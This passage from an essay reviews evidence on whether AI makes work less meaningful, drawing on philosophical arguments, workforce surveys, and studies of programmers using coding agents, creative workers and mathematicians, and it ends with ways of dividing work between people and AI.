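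Adding up the gains and losses would be misleading because, as Montefiore and colleagues argue, the dimensions affect one another. If the illustrator stops drawing, she may become worse at noticing what is wrong with a background. She would then have to accept more of the AI's choices, so losing skill would also reduce her autonomy. The designer's gain in autonomy, however, might make up for seeing fewer colleagues.

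The scheduler's gain may also be smaller than it looks. *Generative AI and Creative Work* (2025) finds that most of those discussing the subject are journalists and technology companies, while artists give a contrary account. In the dominant account, the idea matters more than its execution, and AI democratises creativity by replacing skills that take years to learn with ones people can pick up quickly. The scheduler can now produce a cover in an afternoon, but she hasn't acquired the illustrator's skill. On the practice view, her new ability could still be valuable as a way into design if she goes on to develop her own standards.

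### If the worker finds it meaningful

All of this may seem irrelevant if the worker is happy with what she does. On the subjective view, work is meaningful if the person doing it finds it meaningful. This view explains why a tax accountant may love work that a professional surfer would find unbearable. Althorpe notes that it is the dominant view in management research, much of which aims to make staff more productive by managing how meaningful their work feels.

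Althorpe's argument from adaptation, described in the first section, is one reason to doubt it. He also discusses pointless jobs, such as making elaborate mind maps that nobody will see. This work could demand real skill, and somebody might enjoy it, but he thinks it still lacks something because it contributes nothing to anyone.

A defender of the subjective view can reply that the mind maps are meaningful work for anyone who finds them so. I think the best answer is that the feeling of meaning usually depends on beliefs that could be false. Suppose an editor spends a year improving AI-written articles and finds the work deeply meaningful. She then learns that, because of a software fault, the website has been publishing the original drafts all along. She wanted to help readers and hadn't helped any, so she would probably say that she had been wrong to find the work meaningful, rather than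 that it had been meaningful until she found out.

This answer shows only that a worker's feelings are not enough when they rest on a mistake, for example about who reads her work or how much of it is hers. It doesn't require philosophers to overrule a contented worker who knows the facts. Two editors might both know exactly how much AI contributes, and one might love the work while the other finds it empty.

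### Meaning outside paid work

Even if AI makes jobs less meaningful, people might find meaning elsewhere. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) examines this response to fears of mass unemployment. Danaher, who helped to formulate the achievement-gap argument, argues that people can find excellence, community, status and a way to contribute to society in hobbies and voluntary activities. He thinks these may be better sources of meaning than paid work, which often involves rigid hierarchies and little autonomy. The economist Daniel Susskind adds that work matters so much to people partly because they spend so much of their lives doing it, so in a society with less work they might come to care about other things.

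Scripter accepts that the link between work and meaning could change, but argues that other sources of meaning may be inaccessible to a person who has lost her work, even if they exist. Where most people still have jobs, an unemployed person may see herself as a failure, and she also loses the organisations through which she could contribute on a large scale. People also build their commitments and identities over many years, so a designer who has lost her career at fifty can't simply decide that music will mean as much to her, and she may not be able to play an instrument. A basic income would replace her wages without solving this problem. Scripter worries most about AI because it could eliminate whole occupations quickly, leaving people little time to adjust and no similar work to move to.

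This reply is strongest for people who already have careers. It applies less to a child who has never wanted to be a designer, and Scripter limits his argument to the transition before a society organises itself around something other than work. The reply shows that some people would lose something that is hard to replace, but not that the world would have less meaning overall.

The objection is weaker still for people who keep their jobs. A designer who now spends 40 hours a week approving AI-generated layouts has lost the part of the job she valued but, unlike an unemployed designer, has gained no time to look for a substitute. If AI also shortened her week by a day, she could spend that day designing furniture for friends, which on the practice view could be just as meaningful as designing it for pay. Whether she can do that depends on her employer reducing her hours without cutting her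 pay.

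## What surveys of the workforce show

Surveys of whole workforces have so far found little or no average loss of contentment at work among people who use AI compared with people who don't, although we would expect a loss if the designer's experience were common. Surveys can include workers who have had months or years to get used to AI and to decide what to use it for, whereas the experiments in earlier sections mostly lasted less than an hour. But the surveys measure AI use crudely, and workers who take up AI differ from other workers in ways that could hide a loss.

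### Germany and Finland

In data that follow German workers over time, Giuntella and colleagues (2025) found little link between AI exposure and satisfaction, but slightly lower well-being among people who worked with AI directly. According to Nikolova and colleagues, exposure may have improved satisfaction with health. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* (Khan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) describes longitudinal evidence from Germany in similar terms, and specifies that workers who used AI tools themselves were somewhat less satisfied with their lives and their jobs.

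The results for exposure and for direct use may differ because of how each is measured. Exposure is scored by occupation, so a copywriter who uses AI all day gets the same score as one who never uses it. If AI affected only its users, and half of all copywriters used it, the average effect across all copywriters would be half the effect on users. Asking people whether they use AI avoids this problem, but users and non-users may have differed before AI was available.

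In *AI and Worker Well-Being*, Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026) asked the same question about Finland, using a representative survey of 5,742 employees that Statistics Finland ran in 2023. About 9% of employees said they worked with AI themselves, 19% said only other people at their workplace did, and 71% said their workplace had none. The survey defined AI broadly, including speech recognition and machine translation. Only 99 people said it was "totally true" that AI was an essential part of their work.

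Employees rated their job satisfaction on a single five-point question. To measure work engagement, the survey asked how much they felt enthusiastic about their work, happy when deep in it, and strong and vigorous while doing it. The table gives differences in standard deviations (SD). The comparison group is employees whose workplace had no AI in the first two rows, and everyone who did not use AI in the third. The adjusted figures account for age, health, education, occupation, industry and several other differences.

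| Group | Satisfaction, unadjusted | Satisfaction, adjusted | Engagement, unadjusted | Engagement, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI personally | +0.16 | +0.06 (not significant) | +0.25 | +0.12 |
| Only others at the workplace use AI | +0.12 | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.14 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| AI is essential to own work | +0.21 (not significant) | +0.16 (not significant) | +0.46 | +0.36 |

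Before adjustment, people who worked near AI but didn't use it were almost as satisfied as people who did. AI probably did little to improve the jobs of those who didn't use it, so most of the unadjusted difference seems to come from the kinds of people and workplaces that had AI by 2023. The adjustment removes most of the difference in satisfaction but leaves some in engagement, especially among the 99 heaviest users.

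Bryson and colleagues warn that the small number of AI users in their data makes it hard to detect a link between AI use and satisfaction. But the 95% interval for the adjusted difference in satisfaction between users and non-users runs from about −0.04 to +0.17 SD. If the comparison is fair, using AI did not make Finnish workers much less satisfied on average, and it could have made them somewhat more satisfied.

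The survey did not measure how meaningful people found their work, though, and in 2023 few employees would have spent their days correcting AI drafts. Bryson and colleagues suggest that high trust, strong unions and a generous safety net may protect Finnish workers from the worst effects of new technology, but a study of one country can't test that. They also contrast their results with research based on Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers. Some of those studies found that satisfaction rose with moderate adoption of AI and fell with intensive adoption, whereas in Finland the most intensive users were the most engaged.

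### Surveys of Chinese employees

Three surveys of Chinese employees who already used AI at work found larger benefits. In each, the researchers asked about AI first and about feelings at work roughly two weeks later.

*Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* (Sun, Hu and Su, 2026) surveyed 516 knowledge workers. Those who reported more collaboration with AI tended to find their work more meaningful (a correlation of 0.36) and to be more engaged in it (0.43). *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 360 employees, mainly in technology and finance. On five-point scales, each extra point of AI use was associated with 0.21 points more meaning and 0.32 points more engagement. *Examining the Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Usage on Work Engagement* (Liu and Li, 2025) found that, among 279 employees, heavier AI users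 felt slightly less alienated, or detached from their work. Liu and Li had predicted that AI use would make people feel more alienated.

All three teams measured meaning, engagement or alienation only after measuring AI use, so they could not tell whether anyone's feelings had changed. An employee who loved her job in week one would probably still love it in week three, whatever she did with AI in between. Asking the questions two weeks apart therefore doesn't show that AI caused the feelings.

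Engaged people may also be the first to try AI. Suppose half of a firm's 100 employees rate their engagement at 4.5 out of 5, and the other half rate theirs at 3.5. If 40 of the more engaged employees and 20 of the less engaged take up AI, users average 4.17 and non-users 3.75, even though AI has not changed anyone's engagement. If AI then lowered every user's engagement by 0.2 points, users would still average 3.97, which is higher than the non-users' average.

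The wording of the questions makes this problem worse. Zhang and colleagues measured AI use partly by asking how often people "proactively" started working with AI, which sounds like a question about engagement. They also adjusted for daily hours of AI use, so their results compare people who spend similar amounts of time with AI but differ in how often they say they turn to it. Enthusiasts are likely to say they do so more often.

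Employers differ too. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI adoption in Europe and the United States is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage workers to use AI. If well-run firms adopt AI sooner, their employees could be happier because of good management rather than AI. None of these surveys used random assignment, which would deal with both problems.

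Employees reported both their AI use and their feelings, so the results may also reflect how people answer questionnaires. Someone who tends to agree with statements will score high on every measure. In the survey by Sun and colleagues, the averages for AI collaboration, meaning, creative confidence and engagement were all between 4.2 and 4.3 out of 5. Participants also recruited one another, which tends to produce a sample of people in similar jobs.

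Zhang and colleagues report that AI use was associated with more meaning and engagement mainly where "collaboration quality" was high. But their sample items for quality, such as "AI participates in my decision-making process", measure how much AI takes part rather than how well the collaboration works. Sun and colleagues used similar items to measure the amount of collaboration. The finding is therefore weak evidence that good collaboration makes AI use more rewarding.

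Sun and colleagues also report that creative confidence raised engagement in their regressions but lowered it in a second statistical model, and they count these contradictory results as support for the same hypothesis. The second result may be a misprint, since the simple correlation between creative confidence and engagement was strongly positive.

### How a small average can hide large losses

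Few people use AI for much of the working day, so even a real loss could barely change the average. Generative AI accounted for only 5.2% of US work hours in early 2026. Nikolova and colleagues report that in the European countries Bick and colleagues surveyed, 32% of workers used it for their jobs, but it took up only between 1.5% and 2.8% of hours.

If every hour with AI were 0.5 SD less meaningful than the same hour without it, and other hours didn't change, the average loss across all US work hours would be 0.026 SD (0.052 × 0.5). A typical US user, who spends roughly 12% of her working time with AI, would lose about 0.06 SD, and someone who spends half her working time with AI would lose 0.25 SD. The losses would be larger if using AI also made the hours without it less meaningful, as some of the experiments suggest.

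Modest differences between workers could hide a loss of 0.06 SD. In the Finnish data, adjusting for workers' backgrounds lowered the apparent gain in AI users' satisfaction by about 0.1 SD. If unmeasured differences, such as curiosity or a good manager, inflated the remaining estimate by about another 0.1 SD, AI could have slightly lowered satisfaction even though users still looked slightly happier.

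Gains and losses can also cancel out. In the invented example below, 43% of workers use AI, the same share as in the United States, but it affects them differently.

| Workers | Share of workforce | Change in work meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use AI | 57% | None |
| Use AI for dull tasks | 33% | +0.1 SD |
| Have lost the core of their job to AI | 10% | −0.4 SD |
| **Everyone** | **100%** | **−0.007 SD** |

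The overall change is too small for any practical survey to distinguish from zero, yet one worker in ten has lost a lot. Researchers would miss these losses if they asked only whether people use AI, because users as a group have barely changed either. To find them, researchers need to ask what AI does in the job.

Liu and Li asked workers how far AI had taken over the features that Hackman and Oldham thought made a job motivating, such as autonomy and doing a whole piece of work. For people who scored one standard deviation (SD) below the average, heavier AI use went with less alienation (a slope of −0.40). For people one SD above the average, it went with more (+0.14). At the average, the slope is −0.13, which taken alone would look like a mild benefit for everyone. On these figures, the slope turns positive about 0.47 SD above the average, so if the scores follow a bell curve, heavier AI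 use goes with more alienation for roughly a third of these workers.

This result is more interesting than the averages because a general tendency for engaged people to adopt AI would not by itself explain why the link reverses. But Liu and Li asked people to judge whether AI had reduced their autonomy, and an employee who already disliked her job might blame the software she used most. That could produce the same pattern.

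### What people work for

A loss of meaning matters more if many people work for something besides money. The four-country survey for *What is Work For?* asked workers whether they would leave their job for a guaranteed income and how important they considered things such as pay, purpose, belonging and recognition. Jacobs grouped them by what they rated highest, classing 33% as intrinsic (purpose, learning or contributing to society), 26% as transactional (pay and benefits), 23% as community-oriented and 17% as status-driven.

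These shares varied little with income or between office and manual work, so interest in more than pay extends beyond professionals. They varied more by country. The transactional group made up 38% of classified workers in the United States but 19% in Denmark.

The claim that about three-quarters of people work mainly for something other than money depends partly on how Jacobs handled ties. Of the 6,224 workers he classified, 2,000 gave their top rating to more than one category. He assigned them to whichever category fewer workers rated that highly, so someone who gave both pay and purpose the maximum counted as intrinsic. If he had put every tied worker in the transactional group instead, it could have included as many as 58% of workers. The Indian sample was recruited online and consisted mostly of graduates and office workers. Google DeepMind, an AI developer where Jacobs has a post,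 supported the survey.

The categories are also weak predictors of how much pay people would give up to keep working. Among those who would leave their job for a guaranteed income of up to 120% of their salary, intrinsic workers wanted only about two percentage points more than transactional workers. Including people who refused every offer raised the gap to five or six points. Status-driven workers would leave for less than transactional workers, perhaps because they hoped to find a more prestigious role. Over half of the status-driven workers said they would start a business, look for another job or do similar work.

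Workers differed more in their plans for life without their current job. If they had a guaranteed income but could no longer do the job, 79% of transactional workers would mainly choose leisure or travel, while 57% of intrinsic workers would volunteer or care for others. This gives some support to Danaher's hope that people can find meaning outside paid work, though planning to volunteer is easier than continuing to do it.

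### What people expect and what they experience

Americans are much more pessimistic about the future of work than you would expect from surveys of current workers. The table draws on *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a national survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center that compares all US adults with those who had used a large language model in the previous week.

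| View | All adults | Recent users |
|---|---|---|
| AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates | 83% | 80% |
| Most jobs will pay too little for a decent lifestyle | 68% | 65% |
| If AI makes work less meaningful, people will lose purpose and dignity | 65% | 61% |
| AI will make it harder for workers to flourish within five years | 34% | 30% |
| AI will make it easier for workers to flourish within five years | 26% | 30% |

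In addition, 62% of all adults expected most available jobs to be dull and unfulfilling. These answers are forecasts, mostly about other people's jobs. The statement about purpose and dignity is not a forecast, because someone who believes that AI will make work more meaningful could still agree that losing meaning would be bad for people.

Recent users were only slightly more hopeful, so using AI doesn't seem to dispel these fears. The comparison understates the gap between users and non-users, because the figures for all adults include the users. A person can find a chatbot helpful and still expect her industry to shrink. Among workers who used language models in their jobs, 46% said that doing the job better was a very or extremely important reason for using them, while 22% said the same about the prospect of a raise or promotion.

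People often expect AI to be better for them than for others. In Jacobs's survey, British and American workers thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves, though Danish and Indian workers thought the reverse. The Elon survey may show a similar gap. Half of workers were very or extremely confident that they could adapt their skills for their current job, and 40% were that confident that they would control their own career path. But 52% of adults agreed that AI would leave most workers with little control over their futures.

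Bryson and colleagues followed people in Finland who had said in 2018 that technology might soon replace them at work. Between 2019 and 2023, these people were generally no more likely than similar workers to change occupation, return to education or lose their job, though they were more likely to be unemployed in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Most of this period came before capable chatbots, so the findings are weak evidence about whether people who now fear being replaced by AI are right.

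Finnish employees who thought technology might replace them were less satisfied at work than others, whether or not their workplace used AI. This fear may make people enjoy their work less, or being unhappy at work may make them more likely to see threats. The fear was more common among people who used AI themselves (15.5%) than among those in workplaces without it (5.4%), so some of the lower satisfaction that German users reported could reflect worry about the future rather than dislike of working with AI.

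### Earlier automation with robots

Industrial robots offer a longer record of how automation affects work. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023), the European study mentioned earlier, covered 14 industries and found that workers reported less autonomy as well as less meaning where there were more robots.

Keen adopters are less likely to skew the study by Nikolova and colleagues than surveys of AI users, because it measured robots by industry and few factory workers choose whether to work with them. Firms might still buy robots for jobs that were already getting worse. The researchers therefore used instrumental variables, a method that isolates changes in robot numbers whose causes are unrelated to how workers feel. The method works only if those causes affect workers' feelings solely through robots.

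They estimate that doubling the number of robots lowers work meaning by 0.9%. If the average worker rates meaning at 4 out of 5, that is a drop of less than 0.04 points. A 389% increase in robots is about 2.3 doublings, so if each doubling has the same effect, meaning would fall by about 2%. The 3.5% fall cited earlier for that increase appears to come from multiplying 0.9% by 3.89. The average loss is small either way, but workers who stayed in the same job while machines took over the work around them may have lost much more.

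The comparison between robots and chatbots is limited because a robot on a production line sets the pace for the people beside it, while a copywriter can often decide when to open a chatbot and which suggestions to ignore. That choice could protect her autonomy, but less so if her agency required her to start from an AI draft or let software set her daily quota of advertisements.

AI that manages people may resemble robots more than chatbots do. Khan and colleagues used a 2024 survey that asked 8,065 employees in 27 European Union countries how often automated systems performed management activities at their workplace. Employees who reported one standard deviation (SD) more of this kind of AI had well-being 0.07 SD lower on average. The link is weak, and the well-being measure combined life satisfaction with being able to pay the bills, so it does not show whether work felt less meaningful.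 Well-being had a stronger link with whether employers provided digital tools or training (0.21 SD), but this may be because better employers provide both training and better jobs.

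## What programmers, writers, artists and mathematicians report

National surveys mostly cover people who use AI for a small part of their work. In programming, however, AI has taken over much of the main activity, which many people find absorbing. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) cites a survey of 684 open-source developers in which about 73% said they always or frequently lost track of time while programming.

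### From writing code to supervising agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, edits files, runs commands and tests the result. Suppose a developer wants to add a search box to a shop's website. Before agents, she would have worked out how to do it, written the code and fixed it until it worked. With an agent, she describes the search box, answers the agent's questions and decides whether to let it run a command on the shop's database. Then she reads several hundred lines of code that she didn't write, to see whether they do what she asked.

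Some developers now write almost no code. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had written none for more than two months. Engineers at Spotify were sending instructions to an agent from their phones on the way to work. These are extreme cases, and Cherny has a product to promote. But *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) cites a study that followed professional developers over time, in which 82% said they spent less time writing code and the work as a whole was moving from creating code to checking it.

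Developers still make most of the decisions about what to build. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) first examines the writings of four well-known programmers who adopted agents early, in 2025. All four decided on a program's purpose and overall structure themselves, broke the work into pieces for the agent and judged the results. When the researchers surveyed 242 developers in August and September 2026, agents were doing more, including some of the planning, but people still made the main decisions. Nearly everyone agreed that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes. The developer with the search box is therefore still accountable for the code, although she knows it less well.

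### Two discouraging figures

Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, followed 22 developers at the software company SAP for several days. None was dissatisfied with AI, and all 22 agreed that it helped with monotonous tasks. But ten disagreed that AI made them feel more fulfilled in their work.

Someone who disagrees with that statement may still think that AI makes no difference to fulfilment. The average answer, 2.91 out of 5, was close to neutral. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest that AI may be automating parts of the job that developers enjoy, such as hands-on coding. This is plausible, but the developers answered before the study began, based on the tools they already used. In the study's test sessions, most of them relied mainly on suggestions that appeared as they typed, so their answers provide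 little evidence about people who hand whole tasks to an agent.

The same developers also rated the tasks they did over three ordinary working days. They rated development tasks done with AI as more mentally demanding than those done without it, by about a third of a standard deviation, and no more productive. The developers may have saved AI for their harder tasks. Still, these ratings don't fit well with their general opinion that AI made their work less strenuous.

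In *The Fast and Spurious*, Afroz, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 415 software practitioners from open-source communities. About half said they were becoming less interested in work. The share was 46% among people who used AI often or always, and 59.6% among those who used it sometimes, rarely or never.

The statement "I am becoming less interested in work" does not mention AI, so respondents could agree with it because they had a bad manager or feared for their jobs. In June, Fortune (2026) reported about 120,000 layoffs in the technology industry so far that year, nearly as many as in all of 2025.

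The gap between the groups could mean that AI keeps work interesting, or that people who have lost interest in their job don't bother to learn new tools. AI may also have made work worse for people who avoid it. One developer in Afroz and colleagues' study didn't want to hand over coding "only to become a professional code reviewer", but reported spending more time on reviews anyway because teammates were using AI without checking its output carefully. If many infrequent users are in this position, comparing them with frequent users makes AI look better than it is. Frequent users had complaints too. One wrote, "I am losing my passion for the craft," despite getting through far more work.

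### More enjoyable but less satisfying

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, all of whom used coding agents, about half of them daily.

| What developers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Agents reduce their workload | 83% |
| Agents make coding more enjoyable | 72% |
| At least five of ten supervision activities are very or extremely demanding | 63% |
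| They sometimes approve code they don't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long | 50% |
| They worry about being held responsible for code they don't fully understand or no longer feel is theirs | 46% |
| Agents make coding more enjoyable *and* reduce their satisfaction with the work | 25% |

On these figures, roughly a third of the people who enjoyed coding more with agents were also less satisfied with their work. As noted in the first section, it is unusual to find one reward rising and another falling in the same people. A developer may enjoy watching an agent build a feature in ten minutes and still feel that she did very little. A more mundane explanation is that some people agree with most statements in a questionnaire, even conflicting ones.

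Enjoyment and satisfaction also seem to depend on different things. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were more likely to say their satisfaction had fallen (a correlation of 0.34). Demanding supervision and frequent agent errors were generally associated with less satisfaction and more self-doubt, but had little connection with enjoyment. The most demanding activity was understanding and reviewing code somebody else had written, which 59% found very or extremely demanding.

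Wu and colleagues surveyed only current users of agents, so their sample excludes anyone who had tried agents and given up. The 72% figure therefore probably overstates how much developers in general enjoy using them.

The worry about responsibility matters because, in Hackman and Oldham's model, people are motivated when they feel responsible for how their work turns out. A developer who approves code she doesn't understand can't take much pride in it, though she will still be blamed if it fails.

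### Less focus and fewer conversations

Between June and September 2026, Mali and colleagues asked 48 programmers to rate 26 activities and experiences twice, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. The table shows average agreement for some of them, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Activity or experience | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching documentation or forums | 4.19 | 2.46 |
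| Deep focus in which time passes unnoticed | 4.25 | 3.02 |
| Control over the design of the code | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| Talking through technical problems with colleagues | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| Losing track of what a piece of code should do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| Switching between tasks in one session | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| Writing large blocks of original code (no reliable change) | 3.44 | 3.52 |

Few programmers will miss searching forums for an error message, but losing deep focus is more serious because it is one of the main pleasures of the job. In an interview for *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026), a developer called Adams grieved for the immersion of "communing with the problem". Adams said that working with agents was full of interruptions and felt like being an air-traffic controller.

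The last row of the table is surprising because other developers say they spend less time writing code. Some respondents probably counted code that an agent wrote on their instructions as code they had written. The ratings also depend partly on memory, and people may remember programming by hand as more absorbing than it was.

These losses could grow as the novelty of AI wears off. In research described by Mali and colleagues, Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart. Both times, 84% said AI had improved their productivity. But among those who answered both surveys, the share who thought it had worsened their mental load, focus or the speed of feedback on their work rose from 14% to 27%. The average ratings of mental load and focus did not change reliably, so this is only weak evidence of a decline.

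Developers also seem to talk to one another less. At SAP, they turned to AI for feedback more quickly than to teammates, even though they did not consider its feedback more helpful. But more than 90% of the people Afroz and colleagues surveyed said that AI had not reduced the number of meetings they attended. Developers seem instead to be asking each other fewer quick, informal questions, which are also how many people get to know their colleagues.

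### What developers hand over and what they keep

Anthropic's staff adopted coding agents earlier than most people and used them more heavily. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). They worked for the company that makes the product and did not answer anonymously, so their complaints are more convincing than their praise.

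Staff said they used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year before. On average, they would not have enjoyed 44% of the work they did with it. Several interviewees said that they gave Claude the boring tasks and kept the exciting ones. Of the AI-assisted work, 27% would not have happened without Claude, so that share didn't replace anything people used to do by hand. But the rest could still include a good deal of work that people used to do themselves and might have enjoyed.

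Developers are also increasingly using agents for the work they most want to keep. Mali and colleagues describe a survey by Sergeyuk and colleagues that asked 481 programmers about five activities. The programmers most enjoyed implementing new features and were least willing to delegate it, while they were happy to give up writing tests and documentation. Yet at Anthropic, implementing new features rose from 14% to 37% of the staff's Claude Code sessions between February and August 2025. These percentages cover only work done with the agent, so they don't show how many features people still wrote by hand. But the increase suggests that developers will hand over enjoyable work once an agent can do it well, perhaps because they want the time it saves.

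About half of the people Anthropic interviewed said they worked with colleagues as much as before. Others saw less of their colleagues. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with fewer questions, but admitted that they now got better answers and learned faster. By June 2026, Anthropic's leaders said the company had adapted to such problems, according to Fortune. Engineers still work in pairs, but increasingly to see how a colleague uses the tools rather than to solve a hard problem together.

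### Writers, artists and designers

*GenAI and Creative Labor* (2026) notes that people long thought creative work would resist automation because it depends on judgement, interpretation and expression. The survey by Shao and colleagues found that creative workers would still like to keep most of this work for themselves. Some who use AI have jobs that resemble the developer's, such as the digital artists in Zhang and Amos's research who fix AI-generated images.

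Artists and writers also have reasons to object to AI whether or not they enjoy using it. The table lists four losses an illustrator might suffer.

| Loss | Example | What could make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Publishers commission fewer covers | Other work, or higher fees |
| Credit | A publisher names the software and leaves her out | Her name on the cover |
| Consent | A company trained its model on her pictures without asking | A licence that she can refuse |
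| Enjoyment | She corrects generated pictures instead of drawing | More time to draw |

These losses can occur separately. A freelance illustrator who doesn't use AI may love drawing as much as ever but lose half her commissions to AI. An illustrator with a secure salary may keep her income and credit but stop drawing. Paying her for the use of her old pictures would be fair, but it wouldn't make her new job more interesting.

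A survey showing that artists are angry about AI would therefore not show that they enjoy their work less. Researchers would have to ask about each loss separately and compare people who use AI with people who don't. Even then, one loss can lead to another. If fees fall, the freelancer may have to take on twice as many covers and rush them, which would spoil her enjoyment even though she still draws every line herself.

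### Mathematicians

In 2026, AI solved several famous open problems in mathematics. A mathematician who had spent years on one of them has lost the chance to solve it first. The developer's loss is less final, because she can still turn off the agent and write the next search box herself.

Mathematicians may be better placed than programmers in some ways. A program can be useful even if nobody understands it, but much of the value of a proof lies in explaining why something is true. Even if an AI writes the proof, somebody still has to understand it, and a mathematician who always wanted to know the reason may be delighted to find out.

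Supervising AI could also be less of a strain. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said it was very or extremely demanding to be unsure whether an agent's output was correct and complete. A computer can check each step of a proof written in a suitable formal language. The mathematician then only needs to check that the formal statement means what she intended, and can spend the rest of her time on the ideas.

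Mathematicians would therefore probably divide much as developers do. Some would miss searching for answers, while others would enjoy getting them or steering an AI towards them. The developers' responses can't show how many mathematicians would be in each group.

### Process or result, seniority, and choice

Anthropic concludes that engineers' reactions seem to depend on which parts of the work they find most meaningful. One engineer found prompting Claude all day neither fun nor fulfilling, and would rather put on some music and write the code. Another had expected to feel scared or bored but realised, "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code." A third missed being absorbed in reorganising code by hand but gladly gave that up for the extra productivity.

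This explanation is fairly convincing, but it rests on interviews. Anthropic does not report how many people were on each side, and nobody asked them before they had agents what they loved about programming. An engineer who likes working with Claude may decide afterwards that she cared about results all along. A similar problem affects Lenny's Newsletter's *How tech workers actually feel about AI in 2026*, which describes a workforce split between people who are thriving and people who are struggling. The best predictor of how people felt, according to a summary co-written by Scott, was what they thought AI had done to their sense of who they were, which is nearly the same question.

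Mali and colleagues compared ratings of programming with and without AI on 26 items, all scored so that higher meant better. The average was 0.64 points lower with AI among the 34 people with at least five years' experience, but only 0.10 points lower among the 14 people with less. About half of this difference between the groups arose because experienced programmers rated programming without AI more highly, and the rest because they rated programming with AI lower.

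The less experienced group was small, and more than half were students. The average also counts a drop in searching forums as a loss, which exaggerates how much the experienced programmers missed. Still, the pattern fits the Anthropic engineer who had programmed for 25 years, got much of their satisfaction from being good at it, and called the change the end of an era. Most of the less experienced programmers had spent two years or less programming without AI, so they had little to miss. But if they never develop the skill, they may never get the enjoyment from it that the experienced programmers did.

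Whether people chose to use AI probably matters too, though there is less evidence for this. Self-determination theory predicts that it would, because being told to use AI reduces autonomy. Developers who have the choice seem to keep the parts of the work they value for themselves. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. One respondent with less freedom complained that AI created more work than it saved but that "we are very pressured to use it." *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports that experienced developers generally enjoy using agents as long as they stay in control. But this means control over what the agent does, which a developer can have even if her employer requires her to use one.

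None of these studies compares people who chose to use AI with people whose employers required it. Mali and colleagues heard from nine programmers who had never used AI. These nine expected programming with AI to be 1.27 points worse than programming without it, while people who had used it rated it only 0.48 points worse. If the nine are mistaken, they may like an agent more than they expect if their employer makes them try one. But they may have avoided AI because they love writing code more than most programmers do, in which case requiring AI would take away the part of the job they care about most.

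## Ways of dividing the work that keep people engaged

An employer who requires staff to use AI can still divide the work in different ways. The copywriter's agency has software write thirty drafts and asks her to pick one. It could instead ask her for the idea first, have her write the draft and the software polish it, or let her decide which advertisements to hand over to the software. The table lists six such choices, which an employer can combine.

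| Design choice | What the person does | What the AI does | Reward it should protect | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person supplies the first idea | Decides what to say and outlines it | Develops the outline | Autonomy, ownership | Time to think |
| The person drafts | Writes a full version | Corrects and polishes it | Competence, ownership | Most of the drafting time that AI could save |
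| AI suggests, the person decides | Weighs the options and answers for the choice | Gathers information and recommends | Autonomy, responsibility | Slower decisions |
| AI waits until asked | Works alone until she wants help | Responds to requests | Autonomy, competence | Help that she didn't know to ask for |
| Some tasks stay human | Keeps the work she values | Takes over the rest | Task meaning, competence | Time that AI could have saved on those tasks |
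| Workers choose | Decides when and how to use AI | Does what she hands over | Autonomy | Uneven speed and quality |

### Who supplies the first idea

In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn compared three ways of writing a story with AI. On the first day, 285 students each wrote a 1,000-word story alone. On the second day, they each wrote another with ChatGPT 3.5, under one of three randomly assigned sets of rules. The rules divided four steps between the student and ChatGPT: finding an idea, outlining, drafting and editing. Four people, two of them fellow participants, rated each story from 1 to 7 without knowing how the student had written it.

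| Rules | What the student did | What ChatGPT did | Quality, compared with confirming only | Satisfaction, compared with writing alone | Similarity of stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing alone | All four steps | Nothing | – | – | 0.647 |
| Confirming only | Wrote prompts without adding ideas, then accepted or rejected the results | All four steps | – | No improvement | 0.779 |
| Own idea | Found the idea and outlined it, then accepted or rejected the results | Drafted and edited | +0.34 | Higher | 0.710 |
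| Copilot | Shared every step | Shared every step | +0.32 | Higher | 0.743 |

Students who only confirmed ChatGPT's work wrote the worst stories of the three AI groups, with ratings lower by about a quarter of the typical spread. They were also the only group whose stories were less interesting than the ones they had written alone. One student felt "super removed from the content of the story" and was far from proud of it. These rules held back good writers most. Students who had done well on the first day wrote better stories when they could contribute ideas, while weaker writers improved under all three sets of rules.

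Total time fell in all three groups, by an average of 36.2% from the first day to the second. Students in every group spent longer on editing, but the total fell because drafting took 68.6% less time. Hosanagar and Ahn found no significant difference in total time between the groups. The students who outlined their own stories spent more time on the outline but saved more time on the draft.

The two designs that included human ideas improved quality, satisfaction and variety over confirming only, with no detectable loss of speed. They also saved time and left people more satisfied than writing alone did, but the stories were still more alike than those people wrote alone.

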